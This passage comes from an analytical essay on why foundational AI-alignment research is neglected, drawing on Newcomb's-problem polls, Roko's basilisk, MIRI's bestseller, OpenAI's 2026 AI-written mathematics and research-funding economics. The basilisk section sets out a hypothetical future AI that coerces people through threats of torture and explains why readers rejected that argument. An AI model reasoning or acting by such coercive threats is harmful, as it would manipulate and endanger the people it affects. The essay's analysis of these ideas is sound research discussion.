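Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, five suggested some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor couldn't exist.

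Some of the letters were ingenious. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, suggested that the closed box might be like an electron in quantum mechanics, neither full nor empty until someone opens it. Nozick asked him to imagine that the back of the box is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week. The choice seems just as hard, although the observer already knows what is inside. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes. He expected to lose the million but thought it worth losing to affirm free will. Another reader said that, before choosing, he would sell the contents of his choice to a bystander for $10,000.

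Nozick also gave readers an argument from the research literature, a forerunner of the smoking lesion. In it, a gene causes both a fatal disease and a scholarly temperament, and a man who may have inherited it would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in the hope of avoiding the disease. Gardner urged readers to look at Nozick's original paper before they wrote again.

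Newcomb's paradox later spread to newspapers and online video. *The Guardian* polled its readers on it in 2016, and Vsauce2's video *A Problem You'll Never Solve* cites the result. Yost and Mebius reported a poll of their own audience in *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a 2026 video for the science channel Veritasium. Minute Physics replied with *The Problem With Newcomb's Paradox*.

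The table compares these polls with a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers and with the 31 decision theorists in a 2009 survey of philosophers.

| Who answered | Year | Responses | One box | Both boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner's readers | 1973 | 148 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Decision theorists | 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| LessWrong readers | 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 32% |
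| *Guardian* readers | 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | 46.5% | – |
| Veritasium viewers | 2026 | over 24,000 | about 67% | about 33% | – |

The *Guardian* poll had more than 200 times as many responses as Gardner's count, but interest didn't necessarily grow 200-fold. Gardner's readers had to write and post a letter, while *Guardian* readers only had to click, and Nozick counted only the first letters to arrive.

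The percentages are a poor guide to public opinion too, because people chose whether to take part and the wording varied. In three sets of experimental data, the share taking one box ranged from 65% to about 90%. The experimenters described the problem differently, and some did more than others to rule out the idea that a choice could affect the past. Oesterheld and Treutlein, in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, gathered all the results they could find. Professional philosophers leaned towards taking both boxes, especially if they specialised in decision theory, while most other groups leaned towards one.

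The popular versions contain a good deal of theory. Yost and Mebius name and explain evidential and causal decision theory, calculate the expected payoff under each, and thank several philosophers for their help. They then discuss nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate can prevent an attack even though carrying it out would gain nothing. They end by suggesting that being rational may mean deciding in advance what rules to live by, which is close to the idea behind functional decision theory.

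A large audience will follow decision theory if it comes with the right puzzle. Newcomb's problem takes about a minute to explain, and most people immediately have an answer. But it was famous long before MIRI worked on it, and people can enjoy arguing about it without wanting to know what a better theory of choice would look like.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that used timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. He imagined a powerful future AI that would have a reason to torture anyone who had thought of it but had not helped to build it. Readers called the idea Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

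LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob, who know each other's source code. Alice must choose whether to leave Bob a large sum of money before he exists. His program does things she likes if she left him the money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Because Alice can read this program before anyone runs it, Bob's threat can already affect her. In Roko's argument, Alice is a person alive today and Bob is the future AI.

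LessWrong readers broadly rejected the argument. According to LessWrong, their main objection was that the AI would have no real reason to carry out its threat once it existed, because doing so could not change when it was built.

A defender could reply that the AI might have a fixed policy of punishing people, since only a threat it is sure to carry out would frighten them. But that policy has to pay for itself:

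value of the policy = chance that people give in × value of their help − cost of the punishments

If people ignore such threats, the first part is zero and the AI is worse off for carrying out the punishments. Under functional decision theory, people should ignore them for the same reason they should refuse blackmailers. So the kind of theory that makes the threat look effective also gives its target a reason to refuse. A more practical problem is that Alice knows Bob's program exactly, but nobody today can read the program of an AI that doesn't exist.

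Roko wanted to discourage people from building such an AI. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, he was using Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's proposed goal for an ideal AI, which was to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. When another user objected that threats of torture would make people storm the institute rather than donate to it, Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob.

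The idea might have been forgotten if Yudkowsky had ignored it. Instead, he called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later said that he had never accepted the argument, but was shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could hurt readers. The ban also stopped LessWrong users from explaining on the site what they thought was wrong with the argument.

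In 2014 David Auerbach wrote about Roko's basilisk for *Slate*, under a headline calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and described LessWrong's users as "freaked out". *Business Insider* said the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them. This summary turned a reason against building the AI into a reason for building it, and gave the impression that LessWrong believed an argument most of its members had rejected. LessWrong has an interest in playing down how frightened its users were, but the objections to the argument hold regardless of how many were frightened.

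Later writers took up Roko's basilisk for other reasons. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced it through a celebrity couple and also connected it to Newcomb's problem. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, still presented it as a "banned" idea that readers might regret learning about. Scholars of religion also took an interest, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats it as an example of implicit religion.

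This coverage brought decision theory to people who would never have read a paper on it, but misleadingly. Someone who knew the field only from these stories could easily think its researchers spend their time worrying about vengeful machines. The basilisk's fame suggests that people were interested in a scary story and a ban, but it is very little evidence that they cared about how agents should choose.

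### MIRI's bestselling book

Little, Brown and Company published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares on 16 September 2025. The book was on the *New York Times* bestseller list dated 5 October. Yudkowsky and Soares had also written the 2017 paper on functional decision theory.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning about superintelligent AI, and its argument depends on how companies build AI today. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that training produces hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers whose functions researchers can't interpret. A reader can be convinced by this without having heard of logical induction or thinking that a theory of idealised agents would help.

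The same worry had led MIRI to agent foundations, but the book brought it to a large audience after MIRI had parted ways with its theorists. The bestseller list ranks books by one week's sales, so the book's place on it doesn't show its total sales. Even sales in the millions would not show that the public was interested in the mathematics.

### Mathematics by an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI selected the results it considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

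Journalists had reasons for caution by then. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had only found existing solutions. The mathematician who kept the list had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of any solution.

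Later claims were much stronger. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove it himself, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Coefficient Giving now supports his new institute. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

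In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The prize for solving it is $1 million.

#### What people have checked

The October manuscripts contain claims about several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. The model's manuscript presents a purported proof of a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, this would rule out an eighth of the strip on each side. If the proof is correct, the result would still be remarkable.

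Mathematicians quickly found mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the original 722. The true share with errors could be much higher, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day.

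OpenAI has translated some of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version when Techno-Science published *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A successful check is good evidence that a proof has no logical gap. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, whether the result is new, and whether it matters.

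News reports disagreed about how much OpenAI's mathematical results had been checked before publication. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as "confirmed" by the panel, but International Business Times reported that the panel had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the panel's job was to advise on how to release the results, and reviewing hundreds of proofs would normally take months or years.

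Engadget also reported that OpenAI had withheld the prompts it used. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the claim that a single agent had solved each problem in one attempt as unverified until others could use the model. The proofs could be correct even if OpenAI obtained them another way.

#### Mathematics or evidence of capability?

Most coverage was about what the results meant for AI. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) said that progress in AI mathematics matters because it means faster discoveries in medicine and engineering. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gave three reasons why the October release was a big deal: the number of manuscripts, the low cost of each result, and the use of computers to check proofs. None of these reasons depends on what the theorems say. Resident's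 *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) compared the model with the mathematicians in *Good Will Hunting* and *A Beautiful Mind*.

Even the figure for cost needed more care than it usually got. OpenAI said that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each family answered one problem and the failed attempts took just as long, then

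4,000 × 3 ÷ 372 = 32 hours per successful family

This is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but it is about ten times the figure in the headlines.

International Business Times gave more attention to the mathematics. It named several of the problems and briefly described each, including a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. A general reader could learn that the problems were old and difficult, but not how the model had solved them.

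Other articles focused on how mathematicians reacted. Mint reported that they worried about the number of papers to review, and about proofs too unclear for anyone to build on. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Terence Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it first.

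The emphasis on capability came from OpenAI as well as from journalists. OpenAI had given the model these problems as a test, after its models had outgrown the existing mathematics benchmarks. It described the May result as a glimpse of a new kind of collaboration between AI and mathematicians. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the advisory panel had urged companies not to turn mathematical results into marketing exercises, which suggests that its members saw this as a danger.

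Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, drew the same distinction in May. He called the unit distance result the first from an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what was coming. Experts can value a proof for either reason, but most newspaper readers can judge only what it suggests about future AI.

The press also covers mathematics produced by people. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was front-page news in 1993. That problem was already famous, as were Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, so reporters could explain why the answer mattered without explaining the proof. *Logical Induction* answered a question that few people outside the field had heard of, so readers had to learn what the problem was before they could be impressed by the solution.

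## Which explanations fit the cases

Engineers, funders and newspaper readers neglected most foundational research for different reasons. Engineers didn't cite logical induction largely because they had no use for it. Philanthropists don't need a product, so they must have lost interest in agent foundations for some other reason, especially since Coefficient Giving found about $170 million for other mathematical work in 2026.

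The table lists seven explanations and what should happen if each is right. A case missing from a row can't test that explanation.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Supporting cases | Contradicting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders pay for and cite what they can use | Research becomes popular with builders once they can use it, whatever its purpose | Logical induction and the transformer; functional decision theory; RLHF | None |
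| Quick checks attract researchers | Methods that are easy to test become popular early | Logical induction and the transformer; the new money for mathematics | RLHF before ChatGPT |
| Larger fields cite more | Correcting for the field removes most of the gap in citations | Logical induction and the transformer, in part | The same two papers, because a large gap remains |
| Counts miss private work and forum posts | Theory published openly does much better | The 2025 paper counts, in part | Logical induction; functional decision theory |
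| Funders expect powerful AI soon | Slow research loses money | The end of MIRI's team | The 2026 grants for mathematics |
| The results were weak | Work that experts praise gets much more attention | The 2016 reviews; functional decision theory | Logical induction; Roko's basilisk |
| The researchers worked outside academia | Other outsiders do badly too, and approval from established researchers helps | MIRI's 2017 grant | The transformer; RLHF; functional decision theory after its journal publication |

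### Usefulness and quick checks

Usefulness explains the behaviour of people who build AI best. Logical induction, functional decision theory and RLHF were all partly motivated by worries about safety, but only RLHF gave companies something to sell, and it became popular once ChatGPT showed that it could improve a product. Usefulness explains much less about people who don't build AI, such as the tens of thousands who voted on Newcomb's problem.

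Theory is not necessarily at a disadvantage just because it is theory. Vannevar Bush, who wrote an influential report on American science policy in 1945, treated basic and applied research as opposites. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, rejected this split and asked separately whether researchers want to understand something fundamental and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom, Thomas Edison wanted inventions that worked, and Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and cures. According to *RIP* in Issues in Science and Technology, Stokes thought that science did best when researchers had both aims.

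Agent foundations resembles Pasteur's research in its aims, because MIRI wanted the theory in order to align future AI, but Pasteur could also test his ideas. He once accidentally gave chickens a weak strain of cholera, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, so he changed his research to find out why. MIRI's theorists studied idealised agents that nobody could build, so no experiment could surprise them in this way.

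Companies value basic research on problems they already have. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, cites two surveys in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had contributed most to their success. Research in most of these fields aimed at both understanding and practical use, and Nelson puts computer science in the same group.

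AI developers care less about whether a method can be tested quickly than about whether it is useful, since RLHF was easy to test for years before it became popular. Funders seem to care more than developers do about whether work can be checked, but they can check only whether a theorem is correct, not whether it will make AI safer.

A preference for visible results could change a whole field without anyone intending it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't trust their other evidence. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results and keeps his funding.

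Suppose that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year one in five of the people on hard problems produces something that gets a grant renewed, compared with four in five on easy problems. After two years the numbers still working are

hard problems: 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2

easy problems: 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32

This can happen even if no funder dislikes hard problems. MIRI's history fits this explanation only in part. Its leaders gave up on agent foundations much as Alice gave up on her problem, but they had enough money to continue.

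### Field size and missing papers

Field size explains some of the gap in citations, though the transformer paper would probably keep a large lead even after a generous correction for it. So many researchers work on neural networks partly because companies pay for research they can use, so field size is itself partly a result of usefulness.

Ordinary databases miss much theory because theorists often publish on forums. But hidden work explains little of how AI researchers received logical induction and functional decision theory, since both were public and neither became popular.

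### Short timelines and weak results

Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain why MIRI ended its agent foundations team, which it didn't expect to produce results in time. If other funders thought the same way, we would expect them to have avoided slow mathematical research in 2026. Coefficient Giving's $170 million doesn't rule this out, because it was at most 17% of the more than $1 billion that the funder expected to commit that year. A funder whose budget is growing that fast can spend more on slow research while still preferring research that produces results quickly.

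Weak results partly explain what happened to agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were mostly unimpressed, and philosophers found serious faults in functional decision theory. But builders ignored logical induction even though Aaronson and a respected machine learning researcher praised it, and Roko's basilisk became famous although LessWrong readers broadly rejected the argument for it. Quality seems to have mattered to the few people who examined the work closely, such as reviewers, and much less to everyone else.

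### Recognition

Working outside academia can't be much of a handicap in itself. Most of the people who wrote the transformer paper worked at Google, and the main papers on RLHF came largely from company laboratories. But these researchers had well-known employers, so the problem for outsiders like MIRI might be a lack of recognition.

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. It appeared mainly when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately.

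Readers can't read everything, so they have a practical reason to rely on authors' names. In research that Merton cites, a typical chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and psychologists based 15% to 23% of their reading choices on the author. Reviewers also rely on names. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it.

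Merton's idea fits some funding decisions. One eminent researcher's praise for logical induction helped MIRI win a much larger grant in 2017. Coefficient Giving approved a grant for Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, in 12 days, while Demski was still looking for funding more than a month after leaving MIRI. This comparison is at most suggestive, because the two men proposed different work, two years apart, and the funder had far more money in 2026.

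Recognition explains less about which ideas become popular among researchers. RLHF came from two of the best-known AI laboratories and still attracted little work for several years. Functional decision theory was published in a prestigious journal but did not enter the mainstream. To test Merton's idea fairly, a famous professor and an unknown researcher would have to publish the same theorem, and nobody seems to have done this for logical induction.

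A well-known organisation can also damage a field's reputation by giving up on it. According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. MIRI had tried only some of the possible approaches, so its decision was weaker evidence than they thought.

### Why markets leave basic research to donors

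Economists have a general explanation for why companies pay for too little research. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) stressed that inventors respond strongly to expected profits. In another paper that year, he argued that the benefits of basic research often go to people who did not pay for it. A company with many products has a better chance of using an unexpected discovery, but it may have to wait years for a return.

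In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons for the shortage. Research may fail, and companies can't fully insure themselves against failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. Competitors can copy the results. And once somebody has discovered something, others can use it at almost no extra cost, so any price high enough to reward the discoverer will keep some of them from using it.

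The shortage should be worst for basic research, because its results mainly help other researchers. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. She might be able to charge people who use the metal for its heat resistance, but she would find it much harder to charge a second inventor who hears of the discovery, tests related metals and finds a better one.

Suppose that a theory costs $2 million to develop and has a 10% chance of producing $100 million in benefits, of which the company that pays for it could keep 5%. The expected benefits are

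for everyone: 10% × $100 million = $10 million

for the company: 10% × $5 million = $0.5 million

The research is well worth doing, but the company would lose money on it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to public support for computing research and emphasised that open research guides companies' own work.

Nelson expected a company to support basic research when it had many products that could benefit. Google's decision to publish the transformer is consistent with this, even though competitors could use the design too, because better language processing could improve many of Google's products.

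This theory explains why companies leave agent foundations to governments and philanthropists, but not why those funders prefer other mathematics, since a company would have almost as much trouble making money from a theorem in complexity theory. Nelson came to think that "market failure" was an incomplete explanation even for university research, because it identifies where companies do badly without explaining how scientific communities work or why universities do better.

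Arrow's account of how people buy information is more helpful. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to pay. She may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. Donors to foundational research have the same difficulty. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and a donor without that much time will probably judge a new theory by the field's record.

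### The case for more money

None of this shows that donors should give more to agent foundations research. Arrow's general rule was that public funders should pay for research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, though he warned that such calculations are very uncertain. By that rule, supporters of foundational research have to argue that it compares well with other safety research.

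Supporters of theoretical research start with its low cost. At the earlier figures of $240,000 for a theorist and $495,000 for an experimenter, $10 million pays for about 42 theorists or 20 experimenters for a year. The two grants are equally good if each theorist achieves about half as much as an experimenter. Supporters add that many people who are good at this kind of mathematics would be less useful in machine learning, so funding them takes little away from experiments. These are good reasons to demand less from each theorist, but they don't help if the theory achieves nothing.

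Supporters also point out how few people do this work. Someone who joins a group of eight might find an important idea the others have missed, and probably has a better chance of doing so than the 123rd interpretability researcher. Arrow partly supports this argument. He wrote that people know little about which approach is best early in a line of research, so they should try a wide variety and gradually drop the less promising ones. Sceptics can reply that MIRI began its mathematical programme in 2013 and funders have had time to learn from it. Arrow's argument justifies keeping some theorists at work more clearly than it justifies a large expansion.

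#### Concepts for experiments

Supporters also claim that experimenters will need concepts from theory. Their example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable when people try to maximise it. They say work on this law anticipated goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained AI competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Sceptics answer that the early work on Goodhart's law and on deceptive AI was not mathematical. One supporter was willing to call it "foundational conceptual research" instead. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that theorems are needed.

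A mathematician who works on other aspects of AI safety defends agent foundations by comparing it to quantum mechanics. Everyday intuition failed when physicists studied very small things, so they had to rely on mathematics. Intuitions about today's AI may also fail as systems become more capable, and people would then want a theory of agents to be ready. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* instead predicts that progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come from experiments, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from them, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions".

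In the history of technology, theory has sometimes come before an invention and sometimes after it. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism led to radio. But when William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier, it worked, but not in the way they had predicted. According to Nelson, this led Shockley to realise that the existing theory was wrong or incomplete, and then to do the theoretical work himself. Language models now produce similar puzzles, such as why some of them cooperate with similar players only under certain descriptions. Theorists who start from such puzzles have a better chance of finding concepts that experimenters can use.

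#### Side effects

Supporters think that foundational research is among the kinds of safety work least likely to make AI more capable. One sympathetic reader was less confident and had withheld several ideas for over a year because they seemed relevant to capabilities. The reader asked how anyone could know in advance whether studying how planning works would also help people build better planners.

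The claim that this research is low risk also conflicts with the claim that it produces useful concepts. Logical induction can't speed up AI development much while it is too slow to run, but a concept that helps engineers understand their systems might also help them improve those systems. As the theory becomes more useful, funders can less safely assume that it has no effect on capabilities.

Another side effect of safety research is that it can bring forward the release of an AI. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. Suppose an AI has one flaw that executives understand and another that they don't. They will release the AI once the first flaw is fixed, even if the second remains, so fixing the first leaves less time to deal with the second. Dai thinks researchers and funders are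 also likely to overlook illegible problems, and that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

This argument assumes that leaders will hold back an AI when they know it has an unsolved problem. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the scandal in which its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suspected that people neglect many illegible problems for good reason. Dai also acknowledges a counterargument he attributes to Christiano, that people may need to solve some legible problems before the less legible ones.

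Even if Dai is right, his argument supports only some foundational research. It favours work by philosophers who can help a company's leaders understand an overlooked danger. A proof that only a dozen specialists understand does little to make a problem legible to those leaders.

### The case against

Critics say that foundational research has no agreed test of progress. Wentworth replies that experimental alignment research has much the same problem, because everyone can see that a researcher has made progress on something, but not whether it has made humanity safer. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks researchers often turn away from the hardest problems without noticing, then find reasons why easier ones are worth working on.

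He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought much of the behaviour Wentworth criticised was sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. Another found his account of how people avoid hard problems insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity. The reply to the critics therefore only partly succeeds. Experimenters can't measure their effect on humanity's survival either, but they usually find out sooner when an idea doesn't work.

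Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the knowledge and ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. In his experience, such people see ways to approach the hard problems, while most students who come through effective altruism clubs do not. The reviewer who defended easier problems said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. But a funder could test his proposal fairly cheaply by supporting a small group of physicists for several years. Tsimerman's institute will try something similar with mathematicians.

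The lack of practical uses is a stronger objection in 2026 than it was in 2016. Soares had said that logical induction was not meant for machine learning researchers to use, and basic research in other fields has often taken decades to become useful. Some theory is already closer to practice, though, such as the complexity theory used to analyse debate between AI systems. This supports funding theory in general, but that work drew on an established field and addressed a particular training method, and agent foundations has no equally good example.

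Supporters have several replies to the objection that there is too little time. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and a short deadline makes every approach less likely to succeed. Governments might slow development down. Even if people align the first human-level AI systems, they will still have to deal with much more capable ones. Supporters suggest that human oversight and restrictions on use could keep the earlier systems under control for perhaps a decade or two, giving theorists more time.

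These replies work best for research that has to happen in sequence. If there turn out to be 20 years available, a funder who waits for ten can't make up the delay by hiring twice as many people. But a funder confident that everything will be decided within five years has little reason to pay for an 18-year programme.

### Mathematics done by AI

AI systems that can do mathematics might make such programmes much shorter. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 could presumably also try some open questions about logical induction. A computer could check any proofs written in Lean, which would reduce the need for reviewers.

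Proving theorems is only part of the work, however. Take the earlier example of a theory that needs six steps of three years each. If proofs take up half of that time and AI makes them instant, the programme shrinks from 18 years to

6 × 1.5 = 9 years

Work that began now would finish in 2035, three years after the median date for AGI in MIRI's 2023 poll. The remaining time goes into deciding what to prove. The 2026 results are weak evidence that AI can do this, because OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already stated. The question of what makes part of the world an agent, for example, has no accepted statement that a model could prove or disprove.

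Mathematical AI could also help people build more powerful systems. In 2023 a reader asked one supporter of foundational research whether language models might soon speed up that research. The supporter expected the models to help capabilities research at least as much, and therefore considered more capable models a net loss. If AI halved the time needed for both kinds of work, theorists would need nine years instead of 18, but faster capabilities research might leave them only four and a half years instead of nine.

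Faster proofs by AI models also change what donors should fund. A grant for someone to spend a year proving a well-defined theorem looks less attractive if a model may soon do it in a few days. Funding theorists who find good definitions, or judge whether a theorem is relevant to real AI systems, becomes more valuable. Without them, models may produce many theorems about the questions that are easiest to state, which would worsen the problem Wentworth describes.

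AI might eventually help with the definitions too. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, the follow-up to his post on legibility, Dai hopes that future AI advisors will understand problems that people overlook. Many of these problems are philosophical, so the advisors would have to be good at philosophy. Dai thinks making AI good at philosophy is itself a neglected problem.
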